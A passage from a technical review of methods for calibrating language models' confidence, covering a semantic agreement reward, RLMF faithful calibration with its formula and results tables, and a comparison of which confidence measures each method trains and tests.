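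Most of the semantic reward's advantage over plain RLVR disappears when the model can look up the answer. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues trained and tested the Qwen model with the relevant passages in the prompt. Average ECE over three question sets was 0.141 before training, 0.094 after plain RLVR and 0.085 with the semantic reward. Plain RLVR therefore produced most of the improvement in agreement, and it also raised AUROC from 0.713 to 0.780. The result fits the idea that a correctness reward improves agreement when a model's samples differ because of mistakes it can learn to avoid, and worsens it when the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

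To test whether the benefit depends on how agreement is measured, Yu and colleagues scored the same samples in four other ways. Some used word overlap instead of a judge of meaning, and one weighted answers by their probability. The semantic reward gave better averages than both the starting model and RLVR in 23 of 24 comparisons. All four scores still depend mainly on how similar the samples are, so the result shows transfer within one kind of measure, as CalibSFT did for stated numbers. Yu and colleagues do not claim that their method improves stated confidence or the model's own refusals.

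They also found that, in a Llama model trained with RLCR, samples that gave the same answer to the same question often stated different confidences, and these confidences did not follow how many samples agreed. Identical answers to a question are either all right or all wrong, so the differences in confidence cannot reflect correctness. Training the stated confidence had improved its average calibration in earlier tests but had not tied it to the model's answers.

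### Matching statements to samples

One can also train a model's stated confidence to match the agreement among its sampled answers. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, call this faithful calibration, because the target is the model's consistency rather than its accuracy. A model that gives the same answer in 60% of its samples should state 60% confidence in it, even if the answer is wrong.

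In their method, RLMF, the model writes a confidence score after each sentence, and the researchers estimate how consistent that sentence is with other samples. Let $F$ be the share of sentences whose score is close to their consistency. The model must also predict $F$, and the method compares its prediction $\hat F$ with the actual value:

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2.$$

If a response is more faithful than the group average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by $1 + Z$. For a response with $F = 0.8$, a perfect prediction doubles that part, and a prediction of 0 multiplies it by 1.36. RLMF doesn't make this adjustment for responses below the average. The total reward also includes terms for correct answers and for calibration against correctness. RLMF omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

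Training used 2,000 short factual questions, and testing used ten datasets, including mathematics. The table shows averages over all ten. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match between stated confidence and consistency. The Brier score compares consistency, rather than stated confidence, with correctness.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of consistency |
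|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, starting model | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| With ordinary RL | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| With RLMF | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, starting model | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| With ordinary RL | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| With RLMF | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

RLMF is unusual in having results both for how well a model's statements match its consistency and for how well its consistency matches its correctness. Both improved over the starting model, but the second improvement may not have come from the first, because accuracy also rose, especially for Llama, and the reward had separate terms for correctness. For Llama, RLMF produced more faithful statements than ordinary reinforcement learning but a worse Brier score, so one relation can improve while the other gets worse.

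The main results do not compare the stated number with correctness, which is what a user usually wants to know. The average gap between them is the sum of two others:

$$\text{stated} - \text{accuracy} = (\text{stated} - \text{agreement}) + (\text{agreement} - \text{accuracy}).$$

Perfect faithfulness removes only the first part. The model that always answers A, and is right 60% of the time, would faithfully state 100% confidence and be overconfident by 40 points in both readings. Faithfulness therefore calibrates statements only if agreement is already calibrated, and a correctness reward can disturb that calibration. In principle, the semantic reward could reduce the second part while RLMF reduces the first.

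### Readings trained and readings tested

The table below shows which measure each method trains and what the main results show for each of the four measures. One of the methods is the decision-token loss, which trains the probability of the answer's letter. A blank cell means that the main results include no test of that measure. The last column counts only the model's own decisions, not answers that an outside rule withholds.

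| Method | Reading trained | Token probability of the answer | Stated confidence | Sampling agreement | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-token loss | Token probability | ECE fell | | | |
| RLCR | Stated confidence | | ECE and AUROC improved | | |
| DCPO | Stated confidence | | ECE fell | | |
| CalibSFT before RL | Stated confidence | | ECE and AUROC improved | | |
| CARE | Stated confidence | | Coverage at low risk rose | | |
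| Calibration Agentic RL | Stated confidence | | Better ranking than RLVR, but no coverage at 5% risk on mathematics | | |
| Announced thresholds | Abstention | | | | Hardly followed the threshold |
| Semantic reward | Sampling agreement | | | ECE and AUROC improved | |
| RLMF | Stated confidence, to match agreement | | Closer to agreement | Brier score improved | |
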